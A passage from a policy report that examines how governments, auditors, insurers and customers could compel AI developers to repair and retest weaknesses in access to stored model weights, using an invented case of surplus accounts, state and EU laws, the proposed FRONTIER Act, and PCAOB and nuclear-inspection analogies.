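The letter shows that the government can change who may use a model almost overnight, without a statute written for AI. As RUSI quotes it, however, the letter ordered access to stop and did not require the company to fix a flaw and prove it had done so. Export controls also sort people by nationality instead of by whether they need access. If 40 of the 150 surplus accounts belonged to foreign nationals, a similar letter could force the developer to remove those 40 but not the other 110.

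A company that wilfully violates export controls can be prosecuted, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to 20 years. That threat also affects how developers see the voluntary framework. RUSI describes the letter as a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In such an investigation, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents and answer questions. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and a company that defies the court is in contempt.

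A theft of weights is harder to fit into the FTC's legal powers. Most of the agency's security cases involve companies that lost customers' personal data. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, and a developer could argue that it is itself the main victim of a weight theft. A deception case would be easier to bring. If the developer tells customers that it has removed the surplus access, but the accounts can still read the weights, the FTC can challenge the statement without proving a theft. This makes it safer for a company to publish nothing about its repairs.

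The FTC's settlements are among the few American arrangements that require follow-up checks. They typically last 20 years and require an independent assessor to examine the company's security programme every two years. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Equifax, after the breach that exposed its patching failures, follows this pattern. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each conclusion and can't rely only on management's word. Equifax's board must also certify every year that the company is complying. An AI developer under a similar settlement would risk court penalties if it missed an assessment or otherwise broke the terms.

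Two years is a long time to wait for a check on access to weights, so an order would need to require earlier ones. It would also need precise wording. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without identifying any specific act the company had to perform or stop. An order to "secure model weights appropriately" could fail for the same reason. The closure criterion for the 180 accounts would be much easier to enforce, because a judge could tell from the tester's results whether the company had met it.

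### Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses if it has a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to write a law on AI security. It can't order a company to change an access permission, but it can question an executive under oath about who tested the repair and call the same executive back six months later.

Companies will probably face more of these demands in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, and Democrats and outside groups want to examine how those companies disclose safety incidents. Such an inquiry could cover the security of stored weights, but it doesn't have to.

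If a company ignores a committee's subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. A conviction carries up to a year in prison. But the department is part of the executive branch and may decline to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit can take years. A committee is therefore better at making a company explain itself in public than at getting a weakness repaired within 30 days. It also needs to keep the details of unrepaired weaknesses out of public hearings.

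### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. California has also passed two laws on the people who audit AI systems.

| Law | When it applies | Does it reach the security of weights? | Who checks from outside? | Must the developer repair a finding and have it rechecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, through the developer's published framework | Nobody routinely | No |
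| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, in the same way | Nobody routinely | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Yes, in the same way | A private auditor, every year | No |
| California SB 813 | The state sets up its scheme by January 2028 | Only if a developer hires a reviewer to look at it | A state-designated reviewer, if the developer wants one | No |
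| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from January 2029 | Only if an audit covers it | A registered auditor, if something else leads to an audit | No |

SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Unreleased weights probably include those of a model that customers already use over the internet, because the developer has kept the weights private.

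The law doesn't set a level of security, so its force depends on what the developer promises, and vague promises are harder to enforce. If a developer promises in its framework that staff can read unreleased weights only with an approved need, leaving 150 surplus accounts with access breaks that promise, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general has a much weaker case if the developer promises only "industry-standard access controls".

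SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives developers a reason to retest repairs. A developer that reports a repair based only on an engineer's closed ticket may struggle to show that its belief was reasonable. An independent tester's results would be good evidence that it was, even if a tester later found another route to the weights.

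The state laws are surprisingly weak in that their definitions of a reportable incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), require actual harm. In the Illinois text, theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the search of past logs shows that an intruder copied the entire model, but nobody has yet been harmed, the developer may have nothing to report under these laws. When an incident is reportable, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

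New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that developers must publish their cybersecurity practices, as in California, and that New York's attorney general can enforce some of their duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers dropped third-party audits from the final version.

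New York might still have the most useful state rules on repairs eventually. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade. The department could try to require retests and records of overdue findings if the RAISE Act gives it enough authority. Until it publishes rules, a developer can't know which records to keep.

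### The annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than the other two states. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. A pending federal bill would suspend such state laws for three years.

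From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, but not its security. The annual audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to hire an independent auditor and provide access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

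Suppose an auditor finds in March 2028 that 150 of the 180 accounts lack the approval that the developer promised in its framework. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation, include any recommendations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove details whose disclosure would harm its cybersecurity, and the state is also entitled only to a redacted version.

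The law sets no date for removing the 150 accounts. The attorney general could sue the developer for breaking its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. In the invented case, pausing training for five days to close the last 12 accounts would have cost $3 million, so a company that considered only fines might prefer to pay the fine. The total fine is uncertain, though, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

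The next audit is in 2029. The auditor will probably ask what happened to the accounts, but the law doesn't require them to retest the previous year's findings. The developer could also rewrite its framework before then, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It might then pass the 2029 audit without changing any permissions.

The auditor's right of access is also open to dispute because it covers "materials", which clearly includes a list of permissions but may not include creating a folder from the template or trying to open a decoy file with a removed account. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may support a request for live tests. The auditor should still agree on those tests before accepting the job. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces the same penalties as for breaking its framework.

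### California's laws on auditors

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate checks on AI systems but don't require any developer to undergo one. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate expert reviewers, called independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers don't have to hire one. But they have an incentive to do so, because if someone sues a developer over harm its model caused, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

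Under California's AB 1405, from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with the state's AI laws. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. The auditor must also list in the report anything within its scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. For example, if a company kept the auditor away from the backups, the auditor would have to disclose this.

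AB 1405 does not require the developer to carry out the suggested measures. If the developer does carry them out, the auditor can return to test them but may not audit work that the auditor materially designed. For example, an auditor who recommends removing default access can check the result, but one who writes the storage team's new template should leave the retest to someone else. Registered auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years, which would help a later tester compare new results with the original ones.

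### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers over frontier developers than any American agency. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes the models behind chatbots. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

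The Commission's powers come from four articles, which an investigation would normally use in order:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the 180 accounts, it could ask for the permission list, the approvals and the retest report.
- Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a risk that affects the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
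- Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn.
- Article 101 lets it fine a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores the requested measures. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, an amount it would find very hard to treat as an ordinary cost of delaying a repair.

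RUSI contrasts the Commission's powers, which have a published legal basis, with the American executive order, whose threshold for a covered model is classified. But it also reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office is a regulator. Their reluctance has some basis, since anything the office learns could support a fine, and an independent tester who can't punish anyone may get franker answers.

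The powers are also not fully suited to checking the security of model weights. Article 92 concerns access to the model, but the evidence about the 180 accounts is in the storage system, the staff directory and the logs. None of the four articles gives officials a right to enter a developer's offices. The Commission can ask for logs under Article 91, but it would have to either rely on the company to extract them correctly or persuade it to allow a supervised query.

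Ordering the repair could be slow too. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and legal representatives. The security duty is in Article 55, and the clearest way to order a repair under it is to first carry out an evaluation that finds a serious, substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU. A single set of unnecessary access permissions might not qualify. The Commission could still threaten a fine for breaching the security duty, which may persuade a company to act sooner.

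Article 93 also offers a good way to arrange later checks. Before requesting measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A well-drafted commitment would include the closure criterion, the due date and further tests after three and six months. Even without a commitment, the Commission can request information again later.

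The Act's coverage of models used only internally is less clear. The Act imposes duties on providers that place a model on the EU market, so the developer in the invented case could dispute a request about its unreleased model. The Commission would have a stronger argument if the developer planned to release that model in Europe, or if the same template governed the storage of a model already on sale there.

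### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer should define which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. It should also keep an inventory of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights, use encryption, and strictly control access. Developers should get assurance through measures such as independent security reviews and simulated attacks. The inventory is especially useful for testing a repair, because a tester can compare it with the permissions on each location.

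The code is stricter about theft than the American state laws. A signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody was hurt. It should then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports give the office a record of the repair as it progresses. A weakness that nobody is known to have exploited doesn't trigger them, so the 180-account finding would stay private unless the log search revealed a breach.

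A different EU law, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, covers cloud and data centre companies. National authorities can use it to inspect large providers on site, order security audits and require providers to implement the audits' recommendations by a deadline. An authority could therefore require a European data centre that holds a copy of the weights to fix a security weakness, even if the authority has no power over the developer's main storage in California. The directive works through national laws, so the details vary by country. Whether an AI developer's own online service counts as a cloud service is debatable.

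### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory powers over AI companies and tests models under voluntary agreements. It can publish results, warn ministers or try to persuade a developer, but it can't compel the developer to show it an access list, make a repair or allow a follow-up check.

Other British bodies have some compulsory powers. The Information Commissioner supervises cloud services under 2018 regulations, and can demand information, inspect a provider and require it to fix failings. The commissioner can also compel an organisation to undergo an assessment of how it handles personal data. Either power could apply to stored weights in some cases, for instance if a British cloud company hosts them. But neither was designed for frontier models, and a developer that keeps its weights in another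 country could probably avoid both.

### What voluntary arrangements can replace

Where no authority can demand proof of a repair, a developer may still have promised it to someone else. The value of the promise depends on what the other party can do if the developer breaks it.

| Arrangement | What it could require | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | No legal penalty |
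| Customer contract | Test reports, a right to inspect, notice of overdue repairs | The customer can leave or sue, depending on the contract |
| Government procurement | Certification, a repair deadline and a second assessment | The developer can't win the contract, or loses it |
| Insurance | Proof of controls before cover begins and at each renewal | The insurer charges more, declines to insure or contests a claim |

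The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as focused largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. An auditor appointed under the accord could test a repair to weight storage if the company included it in the audit's scope. If the company left the repair out or cancelled the audit, it would face criticism and perhaps a call from the White House.

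Nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring the accord, but the accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely tells customers that independent auditors have confirmed its security under the accord, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

### Customer contracts

A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a contract that requires the developer to deliver the tester's report on any high-severity finding, allow an inspection, finish repairs by a set date and repeat the tests later. The contract should also specify what happens after a missed deadline, such as a price reduction or a right to leave without penalty. Without such a term, the customer may have to prove its losses in court, which is difficult when nobody knows whether a thief has the weights.

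Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical or important function must give the bank and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit. If an AI developer refuses those rights, the bank shouldn't use that developer for such a function.

Such a clause would cover the service the bank buys, but it may not cover the weights of an unreleased model. Most customers would also lose little if weights were stolen, because their own service would keep working. A customer that has had a model trained on its confidential records has a stronger reason to insist, since a thief might be able to recover some of those records from the weights. Cloud partners and large investors also have more at stake, and they have more bargaining power.

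### Government procurement

The US government can impose conditions as a buyer that it has no general power to impose as a regulator. The Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, shows how this can work for repairs. A contractor that handles sensitive but unclassified information and falls short on certain less critical requirements can get conditional status for 180 days. It must fix the gaps and pass a closing assessment in that time, or its conditional status expires and it can lose eligibility for contracts that require certification.

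CMMC covers the systems that handle the government's information. If a developer keeps those systems separate from its research cluster, it can pass while 150 researchers still have unneeded access to an unreleased model. A contract for a frontier model would have to explicitly require the developer to protect the weights, and set a repair deadline shorter than 180 days, given how quickly an intruder can copy the weights.

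A 2026 dispute shows why procurement is an unreliable substitute for a law. RUSI recounts that the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement with the Defense Department, and that Anthropic sued. The disagreement was about using the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, not about stolen weights. When a government can use its buying power in any disagreement, a developer may agree to an inspection for reasons that have little to do with security, or resist one that it would have accepted from a regulator with a defined task.

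### Insurance

An insurer can ask for proof of a control before it sells a policy and again at renewal. It can't order a repair, but it can refuse to cover losses from a known weakness until someone has retested it. An annual renewal is a natural date for the follow-up check.

A company that gives its insurer a false answer can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multifactor login when it applied for cover. The two sides agreed to void the policy from the start. A developer would take a similar risk if it relied on the storage team's word when it told its insurer that it had removed the 150 accounts.

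Insurers set prices from records of past losses, but very few thefts of frontier model weights are publicly known, which makes the risk hard to price. A policy also covers a limited amount, usually for harm to the policyholder or claims against it. If a stolen model helped someone attack a hospital years later, the victims might never be able to trace the attack to the theft, so the insurer would have little financial reason to insist on a repair that could have prevented the theft.

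## Proposed laws and other industries' methods for enforcing repairs

No American authority could have ordered the developer in the invented case to remove the 150 surplus permissions and then sent someone to test whether they still worked. The most detailed proposal to change this is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office: *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

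### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It sorts them into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier must also fulfill the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties that bear on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |
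| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The framework must cover the cybersecurity of unreleased weights, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for it. The annual auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, describes any material departures and may recommend improvements.

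The Illinois law gives auditors access to "materials". The bill also gives them access to personnel and systems, so an auditor could much more easily insist on trying to log in with a removed account. The developer can still require the auditor to work on its premises and leave without notes.

The definition of a reportable incident is also broader than in the state laws, and includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights even if nobody is harmed. If the log search in the invented case showed that someone had used a surplus account to copy the weights, the developer would probably have to report it. The developer might argue that the access was authorised because the account had permission, so the definition would be clearer if it referred to the company's access policy.

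### From a finding to a plan in 30 days

Section 5 of the bill covers the licensed verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations. A verifier judges whether the developer's protections are adequate, while the compliance auditor mostly judges whether the developer did what it promised. The verifier reports at least every six months, and each report starts a series of deadlines.

| Latest day | Who acts | What they must provide |
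|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verifier | A report to the developer and the Under Secretary, with any weaknesses and recommended corrections |
| 14 | Developer | A written description for the verifier of the corrections it has made or intends to make |
| 21 | Verifier | A signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate |
| 30 | Developer | A report to the Under Secretary that includes the opinion, and a public summary with a redacted copy of the assessment |

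A developer can meet all these deadlines without repairing anything. On day 14 it could write that it intends to correct the permission template, and on day 21 the verifier could truthfully call the plan adequate. The next regular report might not arrive for another five months.

Two provisions could prompt an earlier follow-up. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections. The verifier must also send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that something the developer told the Under Secretary is no longer accurate. This duty might well apply if the developer had promised to correct the template by day 40 and missed that date. But the verifier would have to notice the missed date, and the bill doesn't require it to retest each correction when it is due.

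### How a verifier keeps its licence when a repair fails

To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan that includes its procedure "for prescribing and assessing implementation of corrective action", and the Under Secretary must approve that procedure. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier departs from its plan so far that it can't do its job properly. This requirement is the closest the July text comes to a compulsory retest, and its value depends on how strict the approved procedures are.

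The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it assessed fail to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This doesn't apply if the verifier can show that it reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make that correction.

Suppose the verifier reports the 150 accounts and recommends removing them, but the developer leaves 12 in place and a thief uses one to copy a dangerous model. Under the exception, the verifier keeps its licence if its work was sound. That seems fair, because a private firm can't force its client to change a permission, and without the exception verifiers might refuse the clients that most need checking. The exception also gives the verifier a reason to report problems in writing.

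The exception gives the verifier much less reason to make sure that the developer acts on the weaknesses it reports. A cautious verifier might protect itself by listing every imaginable weakness, which would make the few that matter hard to find. The exception doesn't apply if the verifier's own assessment was deficient, so a verifier that had approved a hopeless plan on day 21 could still lose its licence. The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The risk of losing their licence would therefore be verifiers' main reason to be careful.

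"Acceptable" is a loose standard for this purpose. The bill defines it as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks a model is extremely useful could conclude that it meets the standard with all 150 accounts still in place.

### What a developer risks by leaving a weakness open

A very large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day that it refuses the verifier access, misses a deadline or misleads the Under Secretary in its 30-day report. Section 5 has no penalty for failing to make a recommended correction.

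A developer might still be fined under section 4, which carries the same maximum fine and requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If the framework in the invented case had promised that only approved accounts could read the weights, the company could have been fined up to $25 million for leaving the last 12 accounts in place for the 25 days after the committee's meeting. Pausing the training run would have cost $3 million. A court could impose much less than the maximum, but a daily penalty gives the company a financial reason to finish quickly. It also gives the company a reason to promise less in its framework, so the federal minimum requirements are important.

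Section 8 has much heavier penalties. The Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension of the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the risk. Violating the order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

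This power is poorly suited to controlling access to weights. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, but the Secretary can suspend only the model's development, deployment or internal use. The same 12 accounts could still read a suspended model's stored weights. The Secretary could make removing the accounts a condition for lifting the suspension, but only after finding that the danger was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bill for letting officials see a lot but act only on large events, which is roughly right for ordinary access weaknesses.

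### Trahan's revisions and the conflict with state law

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of an updated bill. The new version would let officials order specific corrections, the main power missing from the July text. An official could order the developer to remove the 12 accounts by a set date, and could use an extra assessment to confirm that they were gone.

How useful this would be depends on details that a summary doesn't give. If officials must first prove a catastrophic risk, they will rarely be able to order a developer to remove a few permissions. If a developer can suspend the order by appealing, it may finish its training run before the appeal is decided. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to release the full text later, but it was still unpublished on 29 November.

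Trahan also changed how the bill treats state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Under the November version, federal law would set a minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force.

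Companies would prefer a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the trade group's own economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate concerns state AI laws in general, so it is little help in working out the cost of checking repairs to weight storage.

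If federal law sets a floor and lets states go further, someone must decide whether a state law is "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. Suppose a state requires repairs within 30 days but accepts the company's word that it made them, while federal law allows 90 days and requires an independent retest. Each law is stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring that the laws be compared duty by duty, so that the developer would have to meet the state's deadline and pass the federal retest.

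The revisions have reduced the bill's bipartisan support. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may advance the bill without him. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### The other proposals, and where each one stands

Advocates of stricter rules have welcomed the FRONTIER Act with reservations. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its 2026 statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

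Other proposals are less developed or have attracted less attention:

- The American AI Security Act dates from 18 September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. It would impose mandatory requirements, unlike the June executive order, which relies on companies' consent.
- The SAFE AI Act was only an outline in November, when Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released it. An outline can't specify an enforceable deadline or penalty.
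- Anthropic's draft bill is a company's proposal. It has no legal force unless a member of Congress introduces it and Congress passes it, and lawmakers should remember that Anthropic would be one of the companies it regulates.

These measures are best judged by what happens after a repair deadline passes. A good bill would start the deadline when the weakness is discovered, require someone outside the company to retest the repair, and attach a consequence to failure that the company can't remove by editing its own framework. The July FRONTIER Act only partly meets the third condition. A mandatory test of a model's capabilities, however strict, would meet none of them.

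LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9925 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill.

### Twelve months to fix it in private

Congress has already written one law that attaches a consequence to an open weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Section 104(g)(2) of the Act gives an audit firm a year to fix problems with its quality controls before the public hears about them. The procedure has five steps:

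1. PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of the firm's audits and its system for controlling their quality. They visit the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years.
2. The PCAOB publishes its report on the audits but withholds its criticisms of the quality controls.
3. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to address those criticisms to the PCAOB's satisfaction.
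4. The firm submits evidence of what it has done, and the PCAOB decides whether that is enough.
5. If it isn't, the PCAOB publishes the criticisms, although the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems in time. This arrangement costs the government almost nothing, gives the firm a definite deadline, and has some effect. Albert Nagy, an accounting researcher, reported in 2014 that smaller audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published such criticisms.

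The rule has been slower and weaker in practice than the 12-month limit suggests. The PCAOB finished a report on Deloitte in May 2008 but didn't publish its criticisms until October 2011. The PCAOB also says a firm can satisfy the rule with substantial, good-faith progress, so a criticism that stays secret hasn't necessarily been fixed. In 2023, inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, and the figure was still 39 percent in 2024. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than that. Even so, a lot of audit work is still poor after two decades of inspections. Large companies can't easily punish a big audit firm by leaving it, since only four firms are large enough for most of them.

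Applying the rule to model weights would require two changes. The deadline would have to be much shorter than twelve months, because in the earlier model of an attacker who needs 60 days on average, a weakness left open for a year has a more than 99 percent chance of being exploited. The published notice would also have to omit details that would help a thief. For example, "One high-severity weakness in access to unreleased weights has been open for 60 days" would embarrass the company without identifying the storage system. Even this notice would reveal that a weakness exists, so the company should have to apply a tested temporary safeguard before the notice appears.

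### How nuclear inspectors close a finding

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a more thorough method. Under the oversight process it introduced in 2000, inspectors rate each finding green, white, yellow or red, from least to most important to safety. Any finding rated above green normally leads to a supplemental inspection.

The plant's owner first investigates the problem, makes its repairs and tells the NRC that it is ready. Inspectors then check whether the owner has understood the cause, whether the same fault exists elsewhere ("extent of condition") and whether the same cause has produced other kinds of fault ("extent of cause"). They also examine whether the corrections should prevent a recurrence and how the owner will find out if they don't. If the owner's answer on any of these points is weak, the finding stays open.

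For a white finding, inspectors mostly review the owner's analysis. For more serious findings, they assess the extent of the problem themselves and consider whether the plant's attitude to safety contributed to it. If a plant has repeated or multiple serious problems, a large team independently diagnoses problems across the whole site.

The retest of the 180 accounts checked the extent of condition by looking for the same fault elsewhere. To check the extent of cause, an inspector would also ask why anyone could write such a template without a security review. If nobody reviews templates, those that control encryption keys or backups may have different faults.

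An accident at Arkansas Nuclear One shows why the extent of a fault matters. In March 2013, a crane dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons, killing a worker and breaking a water pipe. Water leaked into a building that should have kept it out. Later reviews found more than 100 previously unknown flood-barrier faults, nearly all of which would have remained if the owner had sealed only the visible leak.

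The NRC put the plant in its lowest category for operating reactors in March 2015 and returned it to normal oversight in June 2018. The method was thorough but took more than three years, and nobody knows how many of the improvements the owner would have made anyway.

It also depends on inspectors noticing a problem. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's public ratings had been good. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay. A public inspector can therefore accept too much risk for the same reason as the chief operating officer in the invented case.

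### What transfers to AI developers

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons for AI in seven American security regimes, including nuclear, chemical and health care rules. They identified four elements that a regime needs and found that regimes with a weak element have more gaps in security. These elements can be used to compare the two models with the July bill.

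| Element | Audit firms | Nuclear plants | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A board with its own inspectors | A commission with inspectors stationed at the plants | A new official who licenses private verifiers |
| Requirements | Quality-control standards | Detailed rules and licence conditions | The developer's framework, above a federal minimum still to be written |
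| Verification | Inspection every one to three years | Routine inspections, then a supplemental one | An annual audit and a verifier's report every six months |
| Enforcement | Publication, fines, loss of registration | More inspections, fines, shutdown | Daily fines, or suspension for imminent catastrophic risk |

The bill is fairly strong on verification and weakest on requirements. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve with a written specification, but until the Under Secretary sets demanding minimums, an AI auditor may have nothing to check against except a sentence the developer wrote about itself. RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3 could supply much of the missing detail.

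One objection to more detailed requirements is that companies will tick boxes instead of improving security. For example, a company could meet a requirement for quarterly access reviews even if a manager approved each review without reading it. Nuclear inspectors reduce this danger by asking why a fault arose and whether the correction worked, and a verifier could do the same.

Mitch and colleagues also compare four ways of governing AI security. They rate government-enforced standards high on security and compliance but consider them the heaviest burden on industry. Certification as a condition of selling to the government ranks in the middle, an industry-run scheme somewhat lower, and voluntary cooperation lowest. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on case studies and interviews, and nobody has tried any of the full regimes on AI developers. Every scheme except voluntary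 cooperation includes corrective action plans, but only the government-enforced one adds penetration tests by the government.

A shortage of qualified assessors could delay any of these measures. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire a verifier starting one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client. The licensing rules may take 180 days, so the requirement would probably begin at least 18 months after the bill became law. If no suitable organisation qualified, it would never begin. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, yet many of the people who understand these systems work in it. The bill lets verifiers subcontract specialised work, which should help, and requires GAO to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence.

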